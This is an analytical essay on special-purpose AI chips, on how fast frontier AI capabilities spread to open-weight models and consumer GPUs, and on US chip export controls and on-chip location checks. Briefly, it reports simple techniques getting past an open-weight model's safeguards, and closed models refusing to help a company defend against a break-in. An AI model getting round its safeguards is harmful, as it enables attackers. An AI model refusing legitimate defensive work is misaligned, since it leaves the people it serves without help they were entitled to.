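Each Anton 3 chip combines 528 custom processors, 528 circuits that compute the forces between pairs of atoms, and fast links to other chips (Jani 2021, *Anton 3 Cracks Molecular Dynamics*). Shaw and Moraes (2021, *Anton 3*), who built the machine, claim that it is over 100 times as fast as any other supercomputer then available and about ten times as fast as Anton 2. Their team's slides for the Hot Chips conference compare it with GPU results from July 2021 and earlier, some from unpublished internal tests.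 The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center was still inviting researchers to use its Anton 3 in July 2025 (Madrid 2025, *NOW OPEN*). This suggests that the machine was still worth using, but not that it was still 100 times as fast as the alternatives.

Anton's builders could keep redesigning it because they did not depend on sales. Their patron was David Shaw, who had become a billionaire by founding a hedge fund. Hsu had no such patron after he left IBM. The Next Platform puts the team behind Anton 3 at just under 40 people, which is small for the chip industry. The team also changed its algorithms along with the hardware. Anton is still vulnerable to methods that do not need simulation. AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating how its atoms move, although it does not show the movements that Anton calculates.

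The cases differ mainly in who pays for the next version and how much the method changes:

| Hardware | Who paid for new designs | Changes in the method | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess machines | Sponsors who mostly wanted a win over top human players | Large and frequent | PC programs overtook them |
| Lisp machines | A small market of AI programmers | Better compilers reduced the need for special circuits | Ordinary workstations replaced them |
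| Bitcoin ASICs | Miners competing for the same reward | None in the mining function | They displaced every general processor |
| Anton | A wealthy founder | New algorithms, designed together with the chips | Over 100 times ahead in 2021, by its builders' figures |

The market for AI chips resembles the market for Bitcoin chips, because developers keep finding uses for more computation. But AI methods change, as chess methods did, so a chip that depends on one method could become obsolete before its makers recover their costs.

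### AI chips in 2026

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design AI chips for their own data centres, so each can guarantee its designers a customer. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that when general-purpose processors improve by 8% a year, a special-purpose chip with a tenfold advantage over them is worth building once about 27,000 copies are needed. A single cluster for training a large model can use 20,000 chips.

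These companies do not have to outrun general processors, though. Their main rival is Nvidia, whose data-centre GPUs have become special-purpose hardware to a large extent. Since 2017 those GPUs have contained matrix units called tensor cores. In the V100, the GPU that trained KataGo, each unit multiplies two 4 × 4 blocks of numbers in one clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and as many additions. With 640 such units at 1.53 GHz, the peak rate is

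$$640 \times 64 \times 2 \times 1.53 \text{ billion} \approx 125 \text{ trillion operations per second.}$$

The chip's other arithmetic units reach about 31 trillion operations per second at the same precision, so a program that cannot use the matrix units can reach only about a quarter of the advertised speed. The remaining circuits still let a GPU run new kinds of program, but more slowly. Nvidia redesigns its GPUs every year or two, so neither the 8% nor the 48% rate is the pace a rival AI chip has to match.

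Existing software also protects Nvidia. Its programming system, CUDA, made GPUs usable for scientists and AI researchers who had no interest in graphics. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting a program for a new type of chip costs $11 per line, or about $1 million for 100,000 lines. They point out that this cost discourages people from moving to specialized hardware and then discourages them from leaving it. IBM, Sony and Toshiba ended their Cell processor, used in the PlayStation 3, three years after its first major application, partly because it was hard to program.

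A few startups have gone much further than Nvidia towards a single use. In 2024, Etched announced that it was building Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Etched claimed Sohu would be more than ten times as fast as Nvidia's next GPU. Sohu would not run AlphaFold 2, older image generators or most other traditional networks, so Etched's business depended on transformers staying dominant.

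By the time Etched had a product, it no longer advertised the chip as transformer-only. In June 2026 Etched (2026) listed Mamba, which is not a transformer, among the models its systems were running, and described the hardware as suitable for "models of all shapes". This change suggests that Etched's customers or engineers considered a transformer-only chip too risky. The company shipped its first rack in July to the trading firm Jane Street, where David Wu had developed KataGo. Jane Street said it was pleased with early tests, but it is not an independent reviewer, since Etched (2026) also names it as the lead investor in a $700 million funding round. eWeek's *Etched's AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) reported that Etched had released no third-party benchmark results as of 1 July.

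Taalas, a Canadian startup, builds a model's weights into the chip. Each weight sits next to the circuit that uses it, so the chip never fetches weights from a separate memory. Its first chip, the HC1, appeared in February 2026 and runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from July 2024. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, reports that it generates 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Taalas measured this speed at almost nine times that of Cerebras, another maker of specialized AI chips, according to the Russian report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

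The HC1 gives up some accuracy and flexibility for speed. To fit the weights on the chip, Taalas rounded most of them to three bits and the rest to six, which lowers the quality of the answers. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that owners can adjust the model slightly with small sets of additional weights and change how much text it takes into account. They cannot replace the model. Deep Blue's chess chip was more adaptable in this respect, because its team could load new evaluation weights between games.

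A ninefold lead over a rival that improves by 8% a year would last 29 years, but few people will want a language model from 2024 for that long. The useful life of a chip with a model built into it depends on how soon a better model appears. Taalas therefore tries to make redesign easy. It says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months, and falkai's *AI baked into silicon* explains that only two of roughly 100 metal layers have to change. Two months is short compared with Hsu's three years, but owners still have to replace their chips to change models, while the owner of a GPU only has to download a file.

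AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, has bought Taalas for up to $2.9 billion, almost half of which depends on conditions that Taalas has yet to meet. AMD plans to use Taalas's technology alongside its GPUs. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan 48 kat daha hızlı! AMD, yapay zeka modellerini silikona taşıyor* reports that AMD expects GPUs to remain most of the AI market because they can run new models. Nvidia similarly made a $20 billion deal for the assets of Groq, a startup that designs inference chips. Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities* reports that Nvidia unveiled a system based on Groq's technology in March 2026. Both companies are betting that narrow chips will be useful for popular models, while they keep making GPUs that can run new ones.

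This makes it hard to classify the GPU as either special-purpose or commodity hardware. Thompson and Spanuth call it the most common type of specialized processor, and count it as specialized because most software cannot run on it. In the history of Go, though, it was a commodity, because anyone could buy one, and it caught up with Google's TPUs. Both descriptions are accurate. Special-purpose machines have influenced general ones before. *The GRAPE-4, a Teraflops Stellar Dynamics Computer*, about a machine for simulating the motion of stars, notes that the special computers physicists built in the 1980s shaped most of the parallel general-purpose computers that followed. Nvidia likewise brought matrix units to millions of people who bought its cards for games.

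## How soon do AI capabilities reach ordinary processors?

A capability that starts in a data centre can reach ordinary processors in three senses, which may happen years apart. People may become able to run a trained model on a chip anyone can buy, to train such a model on chips of that kind, or to run enough copies to cause large-scale harm.

Chess and Go provide good evidence only about how soon ordinary processors can run a finished program. A chess program on a phone won a tournament 12 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and a Go program on a gaming graphics card can probably beat the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol. There is less evidence about training. Wu cut the computation needed to train a superhuman Go program by a factor of about fifty, but he still used data-centre GPUs. The games provide no evidence about running many copies of a program, because a player needs only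 one copy to win.

### Models that fit on one gaming card

Somala and Emberson (2025), of the research organization Epoch AI, measured the delay for language models in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*. They began with memory, which limits the size of model a card can run. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 29.8 gibibytes, a unit of about 1.07 billion bytes. They set aside 6.6 for the text the model is working on and 2 for other software, and assumed that rounding each weight to four bits would bring it to an average of 0.54 bytes. That leaves room for about

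$$\frac{(29.8-6.6-2.0)\times 1.07\text{ billion}}{0.54}\approx 42\text{ billion weights,}$$

which they rounded down to 40 billion. The older RTX 4090 could hold about 27 billion.

They then fitted one straight line to the scores of the best models within these limits, by release date, and another to the scores of the best models of any size. The average distance between the lines is the lag:

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
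|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| LMArena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests | 6.3 months |

For example, in June 2024 the version of Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights scored slightly higher on GPQA-Diamond and LMArena than the GPT-4 of June 2023, which had an estimated 1.8 trillion weights, about 67 times as many.

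The true delay is probably longer than the table shows. Somala and Emberson warn that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. They also took scores from public leaderboards and from developers, who may not have tested the models with rounded weights. They allowed for only 8,000 tokens of text, while some models that reason at length were already producing 20,000 per answer. Holding that much working text takes about 15 gibibytes of memory, which leaves room on the card for only about 25 billion weights. However, an owner willing to wait longer for answers can keep part of a larger model in the PC's main memory, which would shorten the delay.

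In autumn 2026, Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* still had no newer comparison for consumer cards. The more recent measurements cover open-weight models of any size.

### Open-weight models that still need a server

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download it, but running it may require a server. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max comes in one version with 27 billion weights and another with 2.4 trillion, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026), a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. The smaller version fits on a gaming graphics card. At 0.54 bytes per weight, the larger version's weights alone would fill the memory of 41 RTX 5090 cards. The article also calls Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, impractical to run locally. The open-weight lag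 therefore measures how long a capability takes to leave its developer's control, and the capability can take much longer to reach a home computer.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), also of Epoch AI, put this lag at four months in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. They used a lenient test, recalculating the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counting an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring a higher score outright would have made the lag six months.

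They think even this may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. The wait for a given capability can also be longer than the average lag. GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 with a score of 150, and other closed models did not clearly pass it until November. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 reached 152 in April, more than eight months after GPT-5. The average lag excludes the months when GPT-5 was the leading model, because the method measures only from the day a better model replaced it.

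*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only hacking skills. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

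AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

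AISI's overall range of 4 to 7 months was down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly below the strongest closed American models. By October Zhipu had a successor, GLM-5.3, which Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed six to seven months behind the best closed models. Barry used Epoch's own index of hacking tests, so the gap had not necessarily grown since AISI's measurement. A wider gap would not be surprising, because AISI had warned that its results could not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

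On general tests, open-weight models were again about three months behind closed ones at the end of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, it matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

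Chips may be one reason the lag changes. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the United States had tightened its rules on renting AI chips in Asia to Chinese companies, and that Zhipu had allegedly delayed its releases as a result. American developers were also making it harder to train a new model on the outputs of theirs, a technique called distillation. The article projects that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, but it would be hard to separate the effect of the chip rules from that of the defences against distillation.

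We can only forecast when a gaming card will run a model as capable as the strongest open-weight models. In a conference talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a new model with the abilities of GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called this conservative. GLM-5.2 did about as well on AISI's short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. If Osman is right, these abilities would take about 22 months to get from the closed frontier to a gaming card, well beyond the longest lag in Somala and Emberson's table.

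### How fast the required computation falls

For a capability to move from a server to a few chips, somebody has to find a way to produce it with less computation. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate of such progress from 230 language models. They fitted a formula that predicts how well a model of a given size, trained on a given amount of text, guesses the next word, and attributed the improvement over time to better algorithms. Over nine years the gain was about 20,000-fold, or

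$$20{,}000^{1/9} \approx 3.0 \text{ times per year.}$$

Scher and colleagues also use this rate in MIRI's proposed agreement. Other published estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of the lower ones. Epoch AI reports that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold. The third estimate is from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which found that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. That factor dropped to about three after the analysis was limited to open models, to exclude the effect of competition on prices, and the falling cost of hardware was removed.

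The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Epoch's rate is for the computation needed to train a model, while *The Price of Progress* tracks the price of running a finished one. That price also falls when sellers accept lower profits, which does not reduce the number of chips needed. Training and running a model could have improved at different rates, so the near agreement around three is weaker confirmation than it seems.

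Edwards and Emberson's table allows a rough check on training. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many, and scores 133. A sixfold reduction in 21 months is about 2.8-fold a year, and the true rate between these two models was higher because DeepSeek-V3 also scores better. Developers who are catching up can use earlier models' published methods and outputs, so they may reduce training computation faster than developers at the frontier.

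Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10,000 AI chips today. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, ten chips are enough after

$$t=\frac{\log(10{,}000/10)}{\log g}\text{ years.}$$

| Years from now | Chips needed at 3 times a year | Chips needed at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,333 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 100 |
| 3 | 370 | 10 |
| 4 | 123 | 1 |
| 5 | 41 | 1 |
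| 6 | 14 | 1 |

At three times a year it takes 6.3 years, and at ten times a year it takes 3. The faster rate is probably too high for estimating how many chips are needed, because it includes the effect of competition between sellers. The slower rate leaves out improvements in the chips. If new chips also double in speed every two years, ten of the newest will be enough after just under five years. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, so ten H100s would be allowed.

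### Whether small machines get the same gains

The calculation above assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new kinds of network with different amounts of computation. The LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text. It needed 29 times as much for a harder target, and they estimated that it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of training runs in 2017.

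Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7, or a fifth of nine years' progress on a logarithmic scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes a factor of 60 to the same work, so the papers may define the comparison differently. Either way, the saving grew with scale, so someone with a small budget would have gained much less from the transformer than a large laboratory did. But the gains from a better method of adjusting the weights during training, and from later refinements to the transformer, looked about the same at every scale.

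Better chess software helped even small machines: Stockfish 8 would have played at about Kasparov's level at the speed of a 1990s PC. If much of the progress in language models depends on scale, published rates overstate how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, because the models behind those rates kept growing. Suppose a thousandfold gain included a tenfold gain that came only from training at larger scale. The number of chips needed would then have fallen from 10,000 to 100 instead of 10, and at a threefold reduction a year, getting from 100 to 10 would take another 2.1 years.

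But today's small machines would not have counted as small in 2017. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites another estimate of the transformer's advantage, 20 to 50 times, for training runs of around 10¹⁹ operations. An RTX 4090 at its peak speed performs that many in a day and a half, so its owner already gets most of the benefit that a laboratory got in 2017. The owner still misses the gains that appear only in much larger runs.

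### Training on gaming cards

The best small models in Somala and Emberson's comparison came from companies with far more computing power than a gaming PC. Some were trained on the outputs of larger models. DeepSeek, for instance, trained a model with 33 billion weights on the outputs of its much larger R1. A capability can therefore reach gaming cards early only if a company with many chips produces the weights and publishes them, or if somebody steals them. Controls on large data centres could slow the supply of new models, but they would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

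Without new weights from data centres, people would have to train models on cards they own. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An RTX 5090 running at its peak 8-bit speed performs 2.6 × 10²² operations a year, so one card would need about 220 years. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds every year, then after about 4.9 years one card could train an equal model in a year. A card that ran at only a third of its peak speed would reach that point a year later. Both estimates are optimistic, because a model that barely fits on a card when finished needs several times as much memory during training, and because the savings may be smaller at small scale.

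Many cards together could do it sooner. Running at a third of their peak speed, about 660 cards would have enough raw computing power to train a Kimi K2.5 in a year with today's methods. But they would have to exchange results constantly, and home internet connections are slow. Leela Zero's volunteers mostly avoided this problem because each volunteer's computer could play complete training games alone and send in the results. Training a large language model is harder to split into independent parts, though Sastry and colleagues do not rule out training one this way.

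### Running enough copies

One copy of a capable model on one card may not be enough to do much harm. In AISI's tests, each attempt at the simulated network could use up to 100 million tokens, which at the developers' list prices cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost $46,000 at those prices, but they would run on rented servers. If a future model of the same ability fits on a gaming card and processes 1,000 tokens per second, an attempt using all 100 million tokens would take 28 hours. The card's owner could make about six attempts a week, and would need a thousand cards to make a thousand at once.

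How much this limit matters depends on the kind of harm. Once a model has written a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw), an attacker can use it on a million computers without running the model again. A fraud that requires long conversations with a million people needs a lot of computation for every victim. Chip controls could therefore continue to limit the fraud for years after the first capable model could run on a gaming card, but they would do little against the exploit.

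### Fixed and moving bars

Any machine that played as well as Deep Blue could have beaten the Kasparov of 1997, even if much stronger programs existed elsewhere, because he could not consult them during the game. People who defend against AI systems, however, can use AI themselves. If danger depends on a lead over the defenders, a capability may be frightening when only one laboratory has it and fairly harmless by the time it runs on a gaming card. In that case, chess and Go are a poor guide to the danger, even if they accurately predict when a capability will reach ordinary processors.

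AISI describes the open-weight lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic deliberately used such a lag in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits without help, to selected organizations. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 made strong abilities of the same kind available to everyone about five months later. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in this conclusion, but the American government's testers also ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model for hacking.

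Five months help defenders only if repairs reach users in time. In October 2026 Aiden Ament, Yafah Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, so attackers could use the fixes to find the flaws. Defenders also need permission to use the stronger model. When attackers broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, closed models refused to help it respond because their safeguards could not distinguish defence from attack. According to @IT, the company used one of Zhipu's open-weight GLM models instead.

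For other harms, such as Byrnes's example of a manufactured pandemic, the capability a model needs to cause them stays nearly fixed. Defenders could use a better model to design vaccines, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute them, and the lags in this section are mostly shorter than a year. Critics quoted in RedMonk's analysis reply that building biological or nuclear weapons involves far greater practical obstacles than attacking software. Those obstacles mean that an attacker needs a more capable model, or materials a model cannot supply, but they do not grow as frontier models improve. If a model can overcome them at all, and the lag stays constant, models on ordinary processors will be able to do so one lag after frontier models can. Controls on AI chips can therefore protect people for no longer than the lag.

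## Can a rule or a circuit separate dangerous chips from ordinary ones?

In May 1982 Ken Thompson flew to Moscow to demonstrate Belle at the invitation of Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion. Customs agents had seized the machine at Kennedy Airport in New York after the Commerce Department advised them that it might be of military use to the Soviet Union. Stickel (1982), in *Belle seized*, relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report from 7 June, when customs still had the machine. The seizure was part of Operation Exodus, a campaign against technology exports to the Soviet bloc that had made 370 seizures in nine months. The department would not explain how a chess computer could help an army. Thompson said that the only military use for Belle was to drop it out of an aeroplane, and that the supposedly sensitive parts were on sale in the United States.

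Doug McIlroy, who headed Thompson's department, asked the president of Bell Labs to try his contacts in Washington, but this didn't work. McIlroy (2018), in *Peter Adams photos*, recalls that customs kept Belle for a month and released it after the Labs agreed to pay "a modest fine". The amount is uncertain, as the Chessprogramming wiki gives $600, citing Wikipedia, while a forum poster in Carey and Steelman's *Question about Program called Belle* remembers $800.

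It is also unclear which part of the machine broke the rules. Marsh, drawing on Thompson's oral history, writes that officials told Thompson that Belle's outdated Hewlett-Packard monitor was on a list of banned items. If so, the export rules stopped Belle, which could only play chess, because of an ordinary component rather than its special circuits.

### How the United States defines an AI chip

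The American rules for AI chips also rely on properties that an official can look up. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, first set limits based on a chip's speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then sold versions with slower connections to China. A year later, a rule in the Federal Register (2023) replaced the four original criteria with two simpler paragraphs that leave out connection speed.

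The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second} \times \text{bits per number}.$$

The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Multiplying by the number of bits puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, so a chip that does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. The formula uses peak speed, excluding the advertised doubling from skipping zeros.

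Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without this second measure, a manufacturer could split one fast chip into several small ones, each below the speed limit. A chip meets the definition if it falls into any row of this table:

| Paragraph of the control list | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
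| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

There is an exemption for chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's published speeds put the H100, a data-centre GPU, and the RTX 5090, a gaming card, on the same side of that line:

$$\text{H100: } 1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800 \qquad\qquad \text{RTX 5090: } 838 \times 8 \approx 6{,}700.$$

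| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Controlled |
| RTX 5090, the fastest gaming card of 2025 | 6,700 | 750 | 8.9 | Controlled, although sold for games |
| RTX 5080, the next card down | 3,600 | 378 | 9.5 | Exempt as a gaming card |
| V100, which trained KataGo | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Below every threshold |

Whether the RTX 5080 needs a licence depends on how Nvidia markets it. Its density is well above 5.92, so it would need one if Nvidia sold it for data centres. The rules are also milder for the RTX 5090 than for the H100, since exporters of a fast gaming card can use an exception that requires advance notice to BIS instead of a full licence. Nvidia nevertheless made a slower version for China, the RTX 5090 D. Its advertised AI speed works out to a TPP of 4,750, just under the limit.

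The H100's TPP is only 2.4 times that of the RTX 5090. Larger memory and faster links to other chips also make data-centre GPUs better for training, but these thresholds measure neither. A definition based on arithmetic speed therefore separates the two kinds of chip less well than their prices and uses suggest, and has to rely on what the manufacturer says the chip is for.

The definition would not cover most of the game machines. Belle's search circuits could only add and compare, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, so their TPP would be zero. Each of AlphaGo's first-generation TPUs has a TPP of 736, and the 48 used against Lee Sedol total about 35,000, little more than two H100s. No rule based on TPP would have stopped Thompson at the airport or kept superhuman Go from spreading.

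Regulators have had to change their measure of computer performance before. BIS (2006) replaced a measure counted in millions of operations per second with one counted in trillions, and set new control levels. AMD (2026) still publishes scores on the 2006 measure for its ordinary server processors.

### How the line has moved

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to nearly the whole world. BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule to cover large clusters of AI chips in any country and, for the first time, the weights of some closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

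In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 to China, with 25% of the money going to the US government. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the threshold for requiring a licence. The threshold determines which sales the government reviews, but the government can still approve a chip far above it. In January a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill with a second, higher threshold, above which exports to China would be illegal. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Brian Mast, said he would have no business interfering if Nvidia's chips were only for Xbox games.

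Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit applies to the combined TPP of all the chips, at one site or several linked ones. The same rule requires licences to ship AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

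Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is still enough for a large training run. At a third of their peak 8-bit speed, these chips perform $5 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second, so they could complete a run the size of Kimi K2.5's in

$$\frac{5.8 \times 10^{24}}{5 \times 10^{17}} \approx 11.6 \text{ million seconds, or about four and a half months.}$$

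Kimi K2.5 was among the best open-weight models in January 2026. The rental limit may keep Chinese developers from much larger training runs, but it still lets them repeat Kimi K2.5's training run without a licence.

The rule can apply to chips sold years ago. If a foreign data centre starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese customer, its operator needs permission even though the chips never move, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what an online shop or a social network shows its users. These can run on the same GPUs as a language model, so telling the two uses apart depends on what operators know about their customers.

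The legal basis for this is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Congress may now pass one. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that party leaders agreed in early December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict remote access and block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are, and the Match Act covers chip-making machines. None of the bills was law yet, and Nvidia had already stopped selling the H200 to China.

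### Checking where a chip is

On-chip mechanisms would replace some of this paperwork with checks by the hardware. The simplest establishes a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back, which proves that this particular chip replied. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of $t$ milliseconds means the chip is at most

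$$d = \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t \text{ kilometres away.}$$

If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore within three milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres and cannot be in China. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because network traffic may have delayed it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

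A partial version already exists in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a program that data-centre operators install on their servers. It sends information from the GPUs to Nvidia, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses communication delays to check whether a chip is where it should be. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, five times the 20,000 that a large training run can use. But Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports no stated penalty for customers who fail to comply.

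The tool works only on recent data-centre GPUs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and the two generations after it. Only the two later generations can prove cryptographically that a chip is genuine and its settings unaltered. The tool does not cover older GPUs, gaming cards, chips from other manufacturers, or smuggled chips whose owners never install the program.

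The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check, though not necessarily a location signal. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee approved in March. On Rehman's reading, the Commerce Department would have a year to impose one of several methods, including location signals and periodic inspections. If it then wanted stronger mechanisms, it would have two years to study them and two more to require them, so they might not be compulsory until about 2030. Rehman says she has no legal training, but the deadlines are in the passages she quotes. She also thinks inspections should be unannounced, as they can be at nuclear sites.

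The requirement applies when somebody exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would not cover a chip already in a foreign data centre until somebody transferred it. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes the committee's version as light regulation that does not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch.

The chip industry's trade association had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least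 for identifying which country a chip is in.

### Licences that expire and meters that count

A chip that reports its location can still run any program there. A licence that expires would give a government or manufacturer more control. In the usual proposal, the chip contains a counter and a key for checking signatures. The licensing body sends the owner a signed file that identifies the chip and allows it, say, 90 days of work. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it runs, and slows or stops at zero unless the owner has loaded a new file. This needs no shutdown command, so a stolen chip would slow or stop even if it never went online again.

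No government requires AI chips to have a licence to operate, but Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require one for advanced GPUs and have it checked before they could connect to a network. A secure counter has to be built into the chip from the start, so a licence scheme would mainly affect future chips. A software update could add a weaker form of licensing to some recent GPUs if their owners agreed to install it. Most chips sold before such a law would keep running without a licence until they wore out or became too slow to be worth the electricity.

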